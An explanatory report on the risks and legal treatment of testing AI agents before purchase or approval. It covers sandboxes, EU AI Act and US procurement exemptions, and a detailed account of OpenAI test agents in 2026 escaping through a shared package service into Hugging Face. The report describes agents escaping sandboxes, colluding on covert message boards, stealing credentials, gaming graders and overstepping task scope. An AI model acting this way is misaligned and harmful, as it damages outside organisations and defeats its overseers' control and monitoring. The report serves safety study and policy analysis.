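# Containing AI agents during pre-procurement and compliance testing

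## What does it mean to test an AI agent before buying or approving it?

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a browser or a command line, to take many steps towards a goal without a person approving each one. Testing an agent means giving it tasks and scoring what it does. Developers use the scores to decide whether a model is ready for release and what protections it needs. Buyers use them to compare products, and public authorities can use them to check whether a product complies with a rule.

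Some AI laws relax the duties they impose while a system is under test, on the reasoning that a test affects nobody outside it. That was roughly true of language models that only produced text, but it is less obviously true of agents. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) each disclosed that agents under test had acted against real people or organisations outside the test.

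### One run, from task to score

Security testers often use capture-the-flag tasks, in which the agent must break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of data called the flag. For example, a tester might set up two simulated machines, hide a short string of characters on the second, and test whether an agent starting on the first can retrieve it.

The tester needs a test harness, which is the software that gives the agent its task and tools, runs it, records what it does and scores the result. Engineers sometimes split this in two. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, for example, distinguishes the evaluation harness, which runs and grades the test, from the agent harness, which wraps the model and turns it into an agent. A score therefore measures the model and its agent harness together, so the same model may do better or worse inside another company's product.

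The test run begins with a written prompt that sets out the goal, the tools and the scope, meaning the targets, actions and networks the test permits. OpenAI (2026) described a British exercise in which the prompt named the simulated networks the agents could attack and listed several systems as out of bounds. Stating the scope does not enforce it, so an agent may well be able to reach things the scope excludes.

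A language model cannot run commands itself. It writes a request, for instance to list the machines on the network, and the harness has the command carried out and returns the result as text. The model reads the result and writes its next request, and this sometimes repeats for hundreds of turns. The commands run inside a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep the agent's actions from reaching other systems. Inspect, AISI's open-source testing framework, sits outside the sandbox and passes commands in. The protocol that accompanies AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* classifies isolation along three axes: which tools the model gets, how strongly the sandbox is separated from its host machine, and what can be reached over the network from inside it. The two-machine example should have no egress, meaning network traffic that leaves the test environment, because everything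 the agent needs is inside.

Bigger exercises use a cyber range, a simulated computer network built for security practice. A range can include an imitation internet, and *Cyber Ranges*, a leaflet from the US standards agency NIST, mentions replica web pages, browsers and email. Testers add realistic detail to learn what a model could do in a real setting. As a result, a realistic-looking target gives the model no clear evidence that it has left the simulation, as Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) points out.

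When the agent submits a string, grading code compares it with the flag and records a pass if they match. The harness also saves a transcript of the run, including the agent's written reasoning, tool calls and results. For many tasks, the grader has to check the outcome itself instead of relying on the agent's account. In Anthropic's example, a booking agent says at the end that it has booked the flight, and the grader needs to check whether a reservation exists in the database.

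Passing a test once proves little, because the same model behaves differently from run to run. Testers therefore repeat each task and choose which measure of success matters. An agent that succeeds on 75% of its attempts has a 42% chance of succeeding three times in a row (0.75³) and a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in three tries (1 − 0.25³). A buyer who wants a dependable customer-service agent needs the first figure, while someone asking whether a model could ever carry out a certain attack needs the second and has a reason to keep running it.

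### From text on a screen to actions

Testing earlier models mostly meant giving them a prompt and grading the response. A dangerous response stayed in a log file until a person copied it out and used it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes an important difference with agents, which can act and directly affect the systems they connect to. An agent with a browser and an account can send a message, publish a file, buy something or log in to a service without a person carrying out the action.

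Whether such an action does harm depends on what the agent is connected to. For example, an agent might run a command to publish a software package. If the sandbox contains a private copy of the package registry, the command changes a practice database that the tester will later delete. If the agent is connected to the real registry, strangers can download the package within minutes. The command and the reply the agent gets can be the same in both cases. The safety of an agent test therefore depends on the systems the agent is connected to much more than the safety of a text test does.

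### Who runs the tests

Developers are the first to test a model. OpenAI measures what a model can do before releasing it to the public and uses the results to design safeguards, according to the company's technical report on its July 2026 incident. Anthropic has run cybersecurity tests since February 2025, starting with Cybench, a set of 40 capture-the-flag challenges, and adding harder sets as the models improved.

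Developers also hire outside firms to test their models, partly for independence and partly because no single company can build enough varied environments. One of these firms is Irregular, a security company that tests models for the leading laboratories. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* reports that the company's pre-release testing typically involves at least thousands of simulations, run on the new model and at least one older model for comparison, and takes about 48 to 72 hours.

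Government institutes test for dangers to public safety and national security. AISI does this in Britain, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, does it in the United States. CAISI's agreements with developers allow for testing in classified settings.

Public buyers want to know which of several products does the job, and how reliably. Except for national security purchases, US federal agencies must now include terms on performance validation and pre-award testing in their solicitations and contracts. The rule covers solicitations issued after October 1, 2025, according to JD Supra's legal summary, *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies*. An agency can run these tests itself or rely on someone else's. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announces draft guidance for both organisations that test the AI they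 deploy and procurement staff who only read the results.

The last group is compliance bodies, which check whether a product meets a legal requirement. The main example is the European Commission, whose powers to enforce the EU's AI Act began on August 2, 2026, according to BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

These testers get different versions of a model to test. AISI can switch off a model's filters because developers treat it as a trusted partner. Developers often give CAISI models with safeguards reduced or removed (NIST, 2026). An ordinary buyer usually tests the product as sold, with its filters on. Much of the extra risk described in the next few paragraphs therefore falls on developers, their contractors and government institutes. But a buyer also takes on risk once its trial connects an agent to live accounts.

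### Why a test can be riskier than ordinary use

A model on public sale has several layers of protection. The developer trains the model to refuse some requests. Safety classifiers, which are separate models, screen requests and outputs and block dangerous ones. The product adds standing instructions and often some monitoring. Capability tests remove much of this protection because testers want to know the most the model could do, for instance if a criminal got past the filters, and a filter that blocks every attempted attack hides whether the attack would have worked. OpenAI runs its cybersecurity tests without the production classifiers for this reason. AISI also switches classifiers off, and its *Incident Report* (2026) describes this as common practice in frontier evaluations. The remaining protections vary between tests. The Anthropic models in the 2026 incidents had no classifiers or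 misuse monitoring but kept their safety training, while in some other tests Anthropic uses "helpful-only" versions that lack it.

Preliminary experiments by OpenAI suggest that a model can behave very differently under test than in a customer's hands. After its incident, the company built a test of how often a model attacks computer infrastructure outside its task. The rate could fall below one percent of the baseline when the model ran with the harness and standing instructions of Codex, OpenAI's coding product, instead of the bare-bones prompts that OpenAI uses on research models. This is the company's own result on a single kind of task, and it covers the effect of instructions and harness but not of classifiers.

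Testers also have to build the containment before anyone knows what the model can do, because the test is meant to find that out. When AISI released its sandboxing tools, it acknowledged that it is hard even to predict which tools an agent will need for a long task, how skilled it will be with them, or whether it will pursue aims that nobody gave it.

The tasks add to the problem because they reward persistence. In a capture-the-flag challenge, the agent must get the flag, but the prompt doesn't say how. Some challenges may have no solution. In OpenAI's testing, no model has solved 198 of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym, which require an agent to find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI also let its agents reason for much longer than its commercial products allow, and found that the longer they worked, the more likely they were to start probing the sandbox. AISI likewise sees good reason to think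 that near-impossible tasks push models to overstep their limits, although some of its agents did so even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly. A customer can tell a stuck agent to stop, but an agent in an automated test keeps going until it succeeds, gives up or runs out of budget.

This kind of persistence already spoils test results in a milder way. Hamin and Edelman, writing for CAISI, searched the centre's old transcripts for cheating and found agents looking up the answers to capture-the-flag challenges online. In at least 4.8% of the logs from one internal security benchmark, an agent passed by crashing the target server instead of exploiting the particular flaw it was assigned, because the grader checked only the result.

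The more runs a test includes, the more likely a rare behaviour is to appear at least once. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* covers 6,390 runs, with nine models each attempting 71 capture-the-flag tasks ten times. Many of the transcripts are longer than 10,000 words. Irregular says the incidents in its own environments occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually late in the run. If the true rate were at that upper limit and the runs were independent, a study of 6,390 runs would have about a 47% chance of containing at least one incident. When Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs, it found six that had reached real organisations.

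Ordinary use involves far more runs than any test, but AISI reports no clear indication of similar behaviour there. The number of runs matters more in capability testing because the filters are off, the tasks are chosen for their difficulty, and there are more runs than a small team can read.

### Three ways a test reaches the world

In a sandbox escape in the strict sense, an agent gets out by defeating a working barrier, which takes skill. OpenAI's agents did this in July 2026 by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in an internal service that supplied them with software packages. This was a shared service, a supporting system that many test runs can reach. The sandboxes had no direct internet connection, but they could connect to the package service, which had wider network access.

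A tester can also leave a connection open by mistake, so that the agent can reach the internet without defeating any barrier. This happened in one of Irregular's environments, where Anthropic told its models in the prompt that they had no internet access when they did. Such a mistake is in some ways harder to deal with than an escape, because a monitor might notice the attack that an escape involves, while traffic over an open connection can look much like the rest of the exercise.

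Finally, the tester may grant internet access on purpose. AISI did so in its 2026 exercise so that agents could download tools and work under the same conditions as a capable human attacker. Irregular argues that controlled internet access is sometimes critical, because real attackers rely on the internet and a scenario without it is less realistic. Tests outside security work use it too. For example, BrowseComp, a benchmark for research agents, includes questions whose answers are scattered across the open web. When the tester opens the connection, the limits on what the agent does to outsiders come from its scope, its training and the people monitoring it.

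## What do "testing only" exemptions cover?

A testing-only exemption frees an AI system from some legal requirements while people are researching, testing or evaluating it, before anyone puts it to use. The EU's AI Act has two general exemptions of this kind, plus special rules for real-world tests. US federal purchasing policy has a narrower exemption, which applies to government agencies but not to the companies that sell to them.

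### Testing before release

The broadest exemption is Article 2(8) of the AI Act. Its current wording, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 2*, exempts "any research, testing or development activity" on an AI system or model before its release. Other EU law still applies to that activity, and the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions.

Release here means either placing a system on the market or putting it into service, as the European Commission's *Article 3* defines those terms. A company places a system on the market when it first makes it available in the EU in the course of business, whether or not it charges. It puts a system into service when it supplies the system to a deployer for first use, or starts using it itself, for the system's intended purpose. A deployer is a person or organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority, other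 than for private purposes. So a company that puts an unreleased agent to work for its own staff in the EU has probably ended the exemption, even if it has sold nothing.

Until release, the developer has none of the Act's duties. For example, it does not have to go through a conformity assessment, the process of showing that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements. But the exemption applies only to the AI Act. Data protection law still covers any personal data the agent handles, and national criminal and liability law still apply. A system that came out of exempt research must also comply with the Act once it goes on the market, according to a recital (an explanatory passage in the law) on artificialintelligenceact.eu.

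The exemption in Article 2(8) may help buyers much less than they expect. It covers only testing done before a product goes on sale, and most products that buyers try out are already on sale. On the plain wording, it does not cover an agency's tests of an off-the-shelf agent. It mainly helps developers, and helps a buyer only when the vendor has built something new.

Developers of large models have a further exclusion. The Act has separate duties for general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks and go into many different products. Its definition of these models excludes those used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, so an unreleased model that a laboratory is testing does not yet count as one.

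### Systems built only for science

Article 2(6) exempts AI systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development, along with their output. Unlike the exemption in Article 2(8), which covers an activity and ends at release, this one applies to the system itself and continues while researchers use it. A physics department could build an agent to run its simulations and use it for years without having any obligations under the Act.

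To be exempt, a system must have been built solely for research. A prototype that a company hopes to sell doesn't qualify, and neither does a commercial agent just because a university is studying it.

But Article 2(6) has no exception for real-world conditions. An agent built purely for research therefore appears to stay outside the Act even if it has a live internet connection and affects real systems. Other law would still apply to it.

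### Testing in real-world conditions

For agents, a lot depends on what counts as "real-world conditions". The Act defines testing in these conditions as temporary testing of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulated environment, to gather reliable data and check whether the system meets the Act's requirements. Such a test does not count as releasing the system if it meets all the conditions in Article 57, which covers regulatory sandboxes, or Article 60, which covers tests outside them.

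This definition suits a hiring tool that a company tries out on real applicants, but it fits many agent tests awkwardly. In a capability test, an agent meant to help people write software may try to break into a network. Breaking into networks isn't the product's intended purpose, and the testers are measuring danger rather than compliance.

The location is also unclear. An agent can run in a company's own data centre and attack a simulated network while connected to the internet, and the definition does not mention network access. If the tester opened the connection on purpose, it is hard to argue that the environment was simulated. If the connection was a mistake, as in one of Irregular's environments, the tester thought the test was closed and had no reason to ask for approval. The definition could refer to either the environment the tester designed or the one the agent actually had. If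 it means the designed environment, the exemption still applies when a connection is accidental, and the outsiders affected get none of the protections below.

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 60* gives the conditions for testing outside a regulatory sandbox. They apply to high-risk systems, which include AI for uses such as education, employment and critical infrastructure, and AI in some regulated products. The provider (the company that develops the system and supplies it under its own name) runs the test, alone or together with deployers.

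Before starting a test, the provider must send the national regulator a plan that covers its aims, methods, location, participants, length and monitoring. If the regulator doesn't answer within 30 days, the provider may treat the plan as approved, unless national law requires an explicit decision. The provider must also register the test and either be based in the EU or have a legal representative there. If a deployer takes part, the provider and deployer need a written agreement on who is responsible for what.

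The test may last as long as necessary, up to six months, and the provider can extend it by another six after notifying the regulator and explaining why. Qualified people must oversee it. Participants must give informed consent and can withdraw at any time without giving a reason. SpringLex's *Article 61 Informed consent to participate in testing in real world conditions* requires the provider to tell them beforehand about the test's aims, conditions, expected duration and any inconvenience it may cause. This consent is separate from consent to the use of personal data. Law enforcement tests are exempt from the consent requirement if asking for consent would make the test impossible, but the test must then have no negative effect on the people involved.

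Regulators can inspect without warning. If a serious incident occurs, the provider must report it and either fix the problem immediately, suspend the test, or end it. The provider also remains liable under ordinary law for any damage.

These protections are substantial, but they mostly cover people who knowingly take part. The Act defines a "subject" as a natural person who participates in the test. An agent with a browser can also affect people who never joined the test, as well as companies, which can't be subjects because they aren't natural persons. It must also be possible to reverse and disregard the system's "predictions, recommendations or decisions". A company can ignore a hiring tool's ranking of applicants, but it can't reverse the effect of an email that a stranger has already read.

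The reporting duty also has gaps. An incident counts as serious only if it results in death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights. If an agent gets into a company's server, looks around and leaves, the incident might not qualify.

### Regulatory sandboxes

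A regulatory sandbox is a scheme in which a public authority supervises a company while it develops or tests a new AI system for a limited time before release. The company and the authority first agree a plan, which can include testing in real-world conditions. This scheme is separate from the technical sandbox that an agent runs in, so a company could join a regulatory sandbox and still run its agent with no technical isolation, if the authority accepted that.

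The main legal benefit of a regulatory sandbox is protection from fines. Under *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes* on ai-act-law.eu, authorities may not fine a participant for breaking the AI Act if it follows the sandbox plan and, in good faith, the authority's guidance. The protection can extend to other laws if the authorities responsible for them also helped supervise and gave guidance. At the end, the participant gets a report it can use as evidence in its conformity assessment.

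Participants remain liable for damage to third parties, and the authority can suspend a test, temporarily or permanently, if there is no effective way to reduce a significant risk. This arrangement is probably better than Article 2(8) for an agent that might reach outsiders, because an authority has at least seen the plan.

Article 58 leaves the detailed rules for running these schemes to the European Commission. Article 59 allows some reuse of personal data inside them, under strict conditions. One is that the processing must not lead to measures or decisions that affect the people the data is about. WilmerHale's *Measures in Support of Innovation in the European Union's AI Act* (2024), a law firm's summary, describes this condition as particularly challenging. An agent working through old emails in a closed system could meet it, but one that replies to the people who wrote them might not.

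### What changed in 2026

The European Union's Digital Omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), amended the AI Act with effect from July 27, 2026. Osborne Clarke's marked-up version of the law, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), shows no changes to the two general exemptions, Articles 2(6) and 2(8). The definition of testing in real-world conditions is also unchanged.

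The Omnibus mostly made real-world testing available to more products. Article 60 used to cover only the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as employment and education. It now also covers AI in products under some EU safety laws, such as medical devices. A new Article 60a lets member states allow real-world tests for another group of products, which includes aircraft and now machinery. Member states that do so must first adopt rules, individually or together, that require a test plan and a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights. The rules must include most of Article 60's conditions, such as consent and oversight, but Article 60a's list of required conditions omits the one that the system's output can be reversed and disregarded.

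The rules on regulatory sandboxes also changed. Each member state must have one running by August 2, 2027, alone or jointly with others. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises AI, may also set up an EU-level sandbox. It would be open to many products where the same company, or group of companies, built both the general-purpose model and the system on top of it. An agent such as OpenAI's Codex seems to fit that description.

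The amended testing rules have applied since August 2, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing and AI regulatory sandbox*. But the Omnibus postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and to August 2, 2028 for regulated products. It also postponed the rules that classify a system as high-risk. It is therefore debatable how strictly Article 60 binds a company before those dates.

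The Omnibus mentions agentic AI only as an example in a list of technology codes for the bodies that certify products. EU legislators were aware of agents in 2026 but left the testing exemption unchanged.

### US purchasing rules

In 2024, the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued memo M-24-10, which set conditions on US federal agencies' use of AI that could affect people's safety or rights. According to *OMB Releases Final Guidance Memo on the Government's Use of AI*, a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, an agency had to do two things before using such a system. It had to write an impact assessment covering the system's purpose, benefits, risks and data, and test how well the system performed in the real world. If the benefits didn't outweigh the risks, the agency was not supposed to use the system. OMB replaced the memo in 2025.

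Separate rules cover buying AI. OMB's October 2024 memo on purchasing, which is no longer in effect, excluded AI that an agency acquired for research, unless the research was meant to produce a particular application for the agency itself. According to Crowell & Moring's *OMB Releases Guidance to Advance Federal AI Acquisition*, the memo also excluded evaluations of a product whose provider was a target, or potential target, of regulatory enforcement, law enforcement or national security action.

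Its 2025 successor, OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (M-25-22), still does not govern an agency's assessment of an AI application when the agency is assessing it because the provider is an enforcement target. This makes sense because an investigator isn't buying the product and doesn't need rules about contracts. That reason no longer applies if the agency later decides to buy it.

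Unlike Article 2(8), this exclusion depends on why the agency is examining the product, so it can apply to a product that has been on sale for years. Neither rule specifies what the system may connect to during the test.

| Provision | What triggers it | What falls away | What remains | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 2(6) | A system built and used only for scientific research | The AI Act | Other law | When someone uses the system for another purpose |
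| AI Act, Article 2(8) | Research, testing or development before release | The AI Act | Other law | At release, or when real-world testing starts |
| AI Act, Article 60 | A real-world test of a high-risk system that meets the conditions | Treatment as a released system | Plan, consent, oversight, incident reports, liability | After six months, or twelve with an extension, if not sooner |
| AI Act, Article 57 | A plan agreed with the authority running a regulatory sandbox | Fines, if the company follows the plan and guidance | Supervision and liability | When the agreed period ends or the authority stops the test |
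| OMB memo M-25-22 | An assessment of a product because its provider is an enforcement target | OMB's rules on buying AI | Other law that binds the agency | When the agency is no longer assessing it for that reason |

### The reasoning behind the exemptions

The general exemptions are based on the assumption that a system doesn't affect anyone if nobody is using it, which is doubtful when the system is an agent with a live email account.

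EU legislators recognised part of the problem. The European Commission's *Recital 141* justifies the conditions on real-world testing by "the possible consequences of such testing on individuals", but the safeguards it lists, such as consent and the right to have data deleted, are for people taking part in the test.

There is still a good case for exempting tests. A company has to test a system to find out whether it meets the requirements, so a law that required proof of compliance before any testing would be impossible to follow. It would also be wasteful, because a developer with ten prototypes might have to take all ten through a conformity assessment even if it planned to sell only one.

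Buyers benefit too, even when the exemption formally belongs to the developer. If testing were slow and expensive, an agency would have to rely more on what the vendor told it. Small companies would find it harder to compete, and some developers would probably test less and leave customers to find the faults. Regulators also need to be able to run a product they suspect of breaking the law without first going through procurement.

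These arguments are strongest for closed tests, where the developer can learn a lot and outsiders face little risk. They also support light rules for tests that use live services, but not exempting those tests from all rules, because the people who bear the risk may be strangers who gain nothing from the result.

### A two-week trial

Suppose a public agency that is thinking about buying an AI agent gives it a working email account and a web browser for two weeks. The agent reads incoming messages, looks things up and sends replies without staff approving each one. Does this still count as testing?

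If the agent is already on sale in the EU, Article 2(8) does not apply, because the trial comes after release. The agency is using the agent under its own authority, so it is a deployer even though it hasn't decided whether to buy, and it has whatever duties the Act gives deployers of that kind of system. Article 2(6) doesn't apply either, because the agent wasn't built solely for scientific research.

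If the vendor's new agent hasn't been released, the Article 2(8) testing exemption clearly covers a trial on a copy of the mailbox with no outside connection. It doesn't cover a trial on a live account, because the agent is then working outside a simulated environment.

The vendor's next step depends on the agent's job. If the agent screens job applications, it is probably a high-risk system, and the trial would need to follow Article 60. Two weeks is far below the six-month limit, but the regulator has 30 days to respond to the plan, so approval could take twice as long as the trial. The vendor would need consent from the applicants taking part, but it could not get advance consent from everyone the agent might choose to email. The agency would also need to be able to undo the agent's decisions.

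An agent that only arranges meetings is probably not high-risk, and Article 60 has no procedure for it. The vendor could apply to join a regulatory sandbox. Otherwise, handing over the agent for the trial looks like supplying it for first use, which would put it into service and end the exemption. However, the Act places far fewer duties on such a system.

In the United States, M-25-22 would very likely cover the purchase. It excludes common commercial software in which AI is a minor feature, such as a word processor that corrects spelling, but here the AI is the main reason to buy. The exclusion for enforcement targets doesn't apply because the agency isn't investigating the vendor. Given the rule on pre-award testing, a trial can be a normal part of such a purchase.

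Under M-24-10, while it was in force, the question was instead whether the agency was already using the agent. If the agent spent two weeks answering real letters from the public, it was doing the agency's work, even if the agency called this a trial. If it drafted replies to a copy of last month's mail and nobody sent them, the agency could fairly say it was still testing.

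## How did OpenAI's agents get out of a sealed test?

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on its own computers broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, without being told to. They were working on ExploitGym, the set of software-hacking tasks, and expected to find something at Hugging Face that would help them pass. Their sandboxes had no internet connection, so they got out through OpenAI's internal package service, which had one.

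### The package store

OpenAI's agents needed packages, which are ready-made pieces of code that programmers download from public registries. To supply them, the company ran its own copy of Artifactory, a package store made by the software firm JFrog. When an agent asked for a package, Artifactory fetched it from the internet, kept a copy and passed it on, so the agent could install it without contacting the public registries itself.

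This design had two weaknesses. Artifactory needed internet access to fetch packages, so an agent that could make it fetch something else could reach the internet. Artifactory also served many runs at once, and many of them logged in with the same credential. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, points out that Artifactory does not keep its users' activity separate. An agent in one sandbox could therefore see traces of what agents in other sandboxes were downloading.

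OpenAI had tested and validated the sandbox beforehand, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The agents got past it by combining flaws in Artifactory that neither OpenAI nor JFrog knew about.

### Agents start leaving notes

The problem began during training, two months before the attack. On May 8, OpenAI unintentionally gave an agent an impossible spreadsheet task, which required files from Google Drive although the agent had no internet access. The agent tried and failed to make Artifactory fetch the files, but it managed to write a file to Artifactory. Four days later, another agent, which was missing a protein database, left a note there: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" By the next day, other agents were finding such notes and adding their own.

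The runs were no longer isolated from each other. OpenAI lets some agents work together through a tool made for that purpose, but it intended most of them to work alone. The agents set up this message board with the login OpenAI had given them, so they didn't need to break anything.

Isolation from the internet failed on May 26, when agents, relying partly on information from the message board, first got Artifactory to send requests to outside sites for them. On the same day, agents in an unrelated research run, which did have supervised web access, found six exposed login tokens for strangers' Hugging Face accounts and used them to create files and a small relay program on Hugging Face's site. OpenAI has found no evidence that this was connected to the July attack, which came more than six weeks later.

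An internal team noticed the message board and the unauthorised internet access around this time. The leaders who later handled the July security incident did not know how significant these signs were.

Meanwhile, OpenAI was training the model that would lead the attack. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) dates the start of that training to June 11, based on a talk OpenAI gave at the Black Hat security conference. OpenAI wanted the model to be persistent and good at working with other agents. The message board and the internet route were both available during its training. OpenAI's later review found that agents probed their surroundings more and more over one of the training runs that produced the model. Some earned rewards by doing so, which made the behaviour more likely to recur.

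### An alert, a shutdown and a restart

On June 26, agents working on ExploitGym used a flaw in Artifactory to turn their shared credential into an administrator's. This was a failure of credential separation, because a credential for downloading packages should not let its holder take control of the package store. Many runs held the same credential, so any of them could exploit the flaw. Within three days, the agents were running their own commands on Artifactory.

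A monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27 about agents scanning the internal network. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and saw that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board and to reach other systems. The on-call staff still advised that the run did not need to stop.

The monitoring tool worked and the staff's diagnosis was largely right, but the alert was handled badly. This was probably because the agents were taking a hacking test, so signs of hacking looked expected. A rule that any activity outside the test's scope ends the run would have removed the need to judge whether the hacking was part of the test.

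The agents' activity then overloaded Artifactory, which stopped working late on July 4. The next day, responders found an account the agents had created for themselves and other evidence that they had administrator control. OpenAI took Artifactory offline and revoked the agents' credentials. Over July 5 and 6 it rebuilt the store, removed the shared credential from new runs, blocked the flawed functions and restricted the requests that agents could make. It also reported the flaw to JFrog. The rebuild happened to wipe the message board.

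OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity tests on July 7. METR reports that researchers launched tens of thousands of agents, many of which ran for days.

The decision to resume was a mistake given what OpenAI already knew. The internal team had seen the message board in late May and the on-call staff had seen it on June 27, but the company treated the outage mainly as a security fault in one product. It fixed the vulnerability the agents had used but didn't change the design. Artifactory still had internet access, the agents could still reach it, and it still accepted some requests without credentials.

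The repairs held for less than two days. Three attempts to reach outside sites through the rebuilt store failed on July 6. Another attempt succeeded just after midnight on July 8 (all times are UTC), about three hours after the earliest runs in METR's data had started.

### From OpenAI to Hugging Face

On July 8, the agents also found a new way to communicate, by writing messages into Artifactory folder names. The board that most of them ended up using began when one agent asked for help with a task it had concluded was impossible. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

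On July 9, an agent took control of the virtual machine around its sandbox and tried to connect to the internet directly. OpenAI's outbound network controls blocked it, but the agent then got out through Artifactory, a shared service that offered a way around those controls.

The same day, agents took over a poorly protected practice application that a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, was running on the public internet. This gave them a machine outside OpenAI where they could work more freely, and they carried out their next steps from it.

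On July 10, an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and posted them to the message board. The next morning, an agent uploaded a dataset that made one of Hugging Face's servers reveal some of its secrets, including production credentials. By that afternoon, agents were running commands on Hugging Face's systems. In under 13 hours, they went from controlling one process on one server to having administrator-level access to several groups of servers.

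Hugging Face's controls failed, as did OpenAI's. Its servers ran instructions hidden in a user-uploaded dataset, and the credentials on those servers gave access to many other systems. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the intruder collected these credentials and moved through several internal clusters over a weekend. The company has since fixed the original flaws and replaced the affected credentials.

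Many of the agents stopped running at the same moment early on July 12, for reasons METR could not determine. Hugging Face locked out the rest on July 13.

### How far the agents got

The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers, the programs that process datasets for its users. They gained full control of at least one server and downloaded four private code repositories. They also obtained credentials for the company's private network, cloud accounts and internal messaging. One agent altered a private repository and proposed a change to the company's code, but the change never went into use.

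Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions by the agents over four and a half days, according to a summary quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). Despite their access, the only customer content the agents reached was five datasets, apparently related to ExploitGym and a similar test called CyberGym. Hugging Face found no tampering with the public models and datasets on its site.

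*How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) calls the breach serious but its immediate consequences limited. That is fair, but the agents could have done far more damage with the access they had. The damage stayed small largely because they were looking for material about a test.

In an update to its first disclosure, OpenAI (2026) reported that agents had also used publicly exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services. They used one account to relay traffic and prepare attacks, and another to store data. They only read from the remaining two. OpenAI also found a few accounts that agents had entered during other tests. Modal says its own platform was never compromised.

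According to METR's report, roughly 1,200 agents communicated on the main message board between July 8 and July 13, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents involved ran on the unreleased research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells.

The number of messages is fairly reliable because it comes from a copy of the board, but the number of attackers depends more on interpretation. METR's team of three had six days on site and more than a thousand very long transcripts, so it used GPT-5.6 Sol to do much of the reading. METR acknowledges that this model made errors and may have been too charitable to the agents. Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, also object that OpenAI chose the investigators and decided what they saw.

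### Eleven days before OpenAI noticed

Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16. It said that an autonomous AI system had carried out the attack. The company said it didn't know which model was involved and had reported the incident to law enforcement. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected.

By then the agents were attacking OpenAI's internal systems again. They had retaken administrator control of Artifactory on July 13. On July 19, agents running on a different unreleased model found a stolen key that earlier agents had left in a part of the store that anyone could read, and used it to get back in. They then took control of a whole research cluster. One agent read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's own security monitoring.

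This activity set off the alert that led OpenAI to discover what had happened. The company began stopping the ExploitGym runs within six hours. On July 20, its investigators found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already replaced two because its attacker had used them. Hugging Face's records also contained the address of OpenAI's Artifactory. OpenAI made its role public on July 21.

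By the time OpenAI acted, the agents had had internet access for eleven days and had been inside Hugging Face for two of them. The alert concerned OpenAI's own network, so if the agents had left that network alone after July 13, OpenAI might have learned about the attack only from Hugging Face.

OpenAI estimates that its current system for monitoring agents' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, although OpenAI improved its monitors using what it learned from this incident. An earlier alert would have helped only if someone had then stopped the run, which no one did on June 27.

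The shutdown took several more days. OpenAI removed Artifactory from the environment and reported by July 23 that it had shut down all runs involving the research model's family. But it found another version of the model still running on July 29.

### Tasks that nobody could solve

Agents faced impossible tasks from the beginning. The agents that first wrote to Artifactory in May were missing files they needed, and the July message board grew out of ExploitGym tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved. These unsolved tasks make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board.

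Some of the tasks are impossible. METR describes one, given to the agent that started the main board. The agent had to retrieve a flag using one particular bug, but the program discarded the output of the faulty code, so the bug could never reveal anything. The agent worked this out after several hours. A human tester would probably have reported that the task was broken. ExploitGym gave no credit for reporting a broken task, so the agent asked other agents for help.

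METR cites an estimate by ExploitGym's creators that 30% to 40% of the targets cannot be exploited in the intended way. That would be at least 269 of the 898 tasks, which is more than the 198 that OpenAI's models have never solved. The grading might explain the difference, because OpenAI's version checked only whether the flag was correct, so a model could pass one of these tasks by getting the flag some other way.

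Within hours of setting up the board, the agents worked out how to calculate the flag for any task, which would have been enough to pass. But they had read the research paper on ExploitGym, which describes a second check on how an agent obtained the flag. They wrongly assumed that OpenAI used this check and spent days trying to fool it.

OpenAI first said that the agents broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers, and Hugging Face concluded the same from its logs. METR concludes that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scoring worked, so that they could make a false solution look real. METR's account is more convincing because the agents already had the flags, and because METR could read their messages and reasoning.

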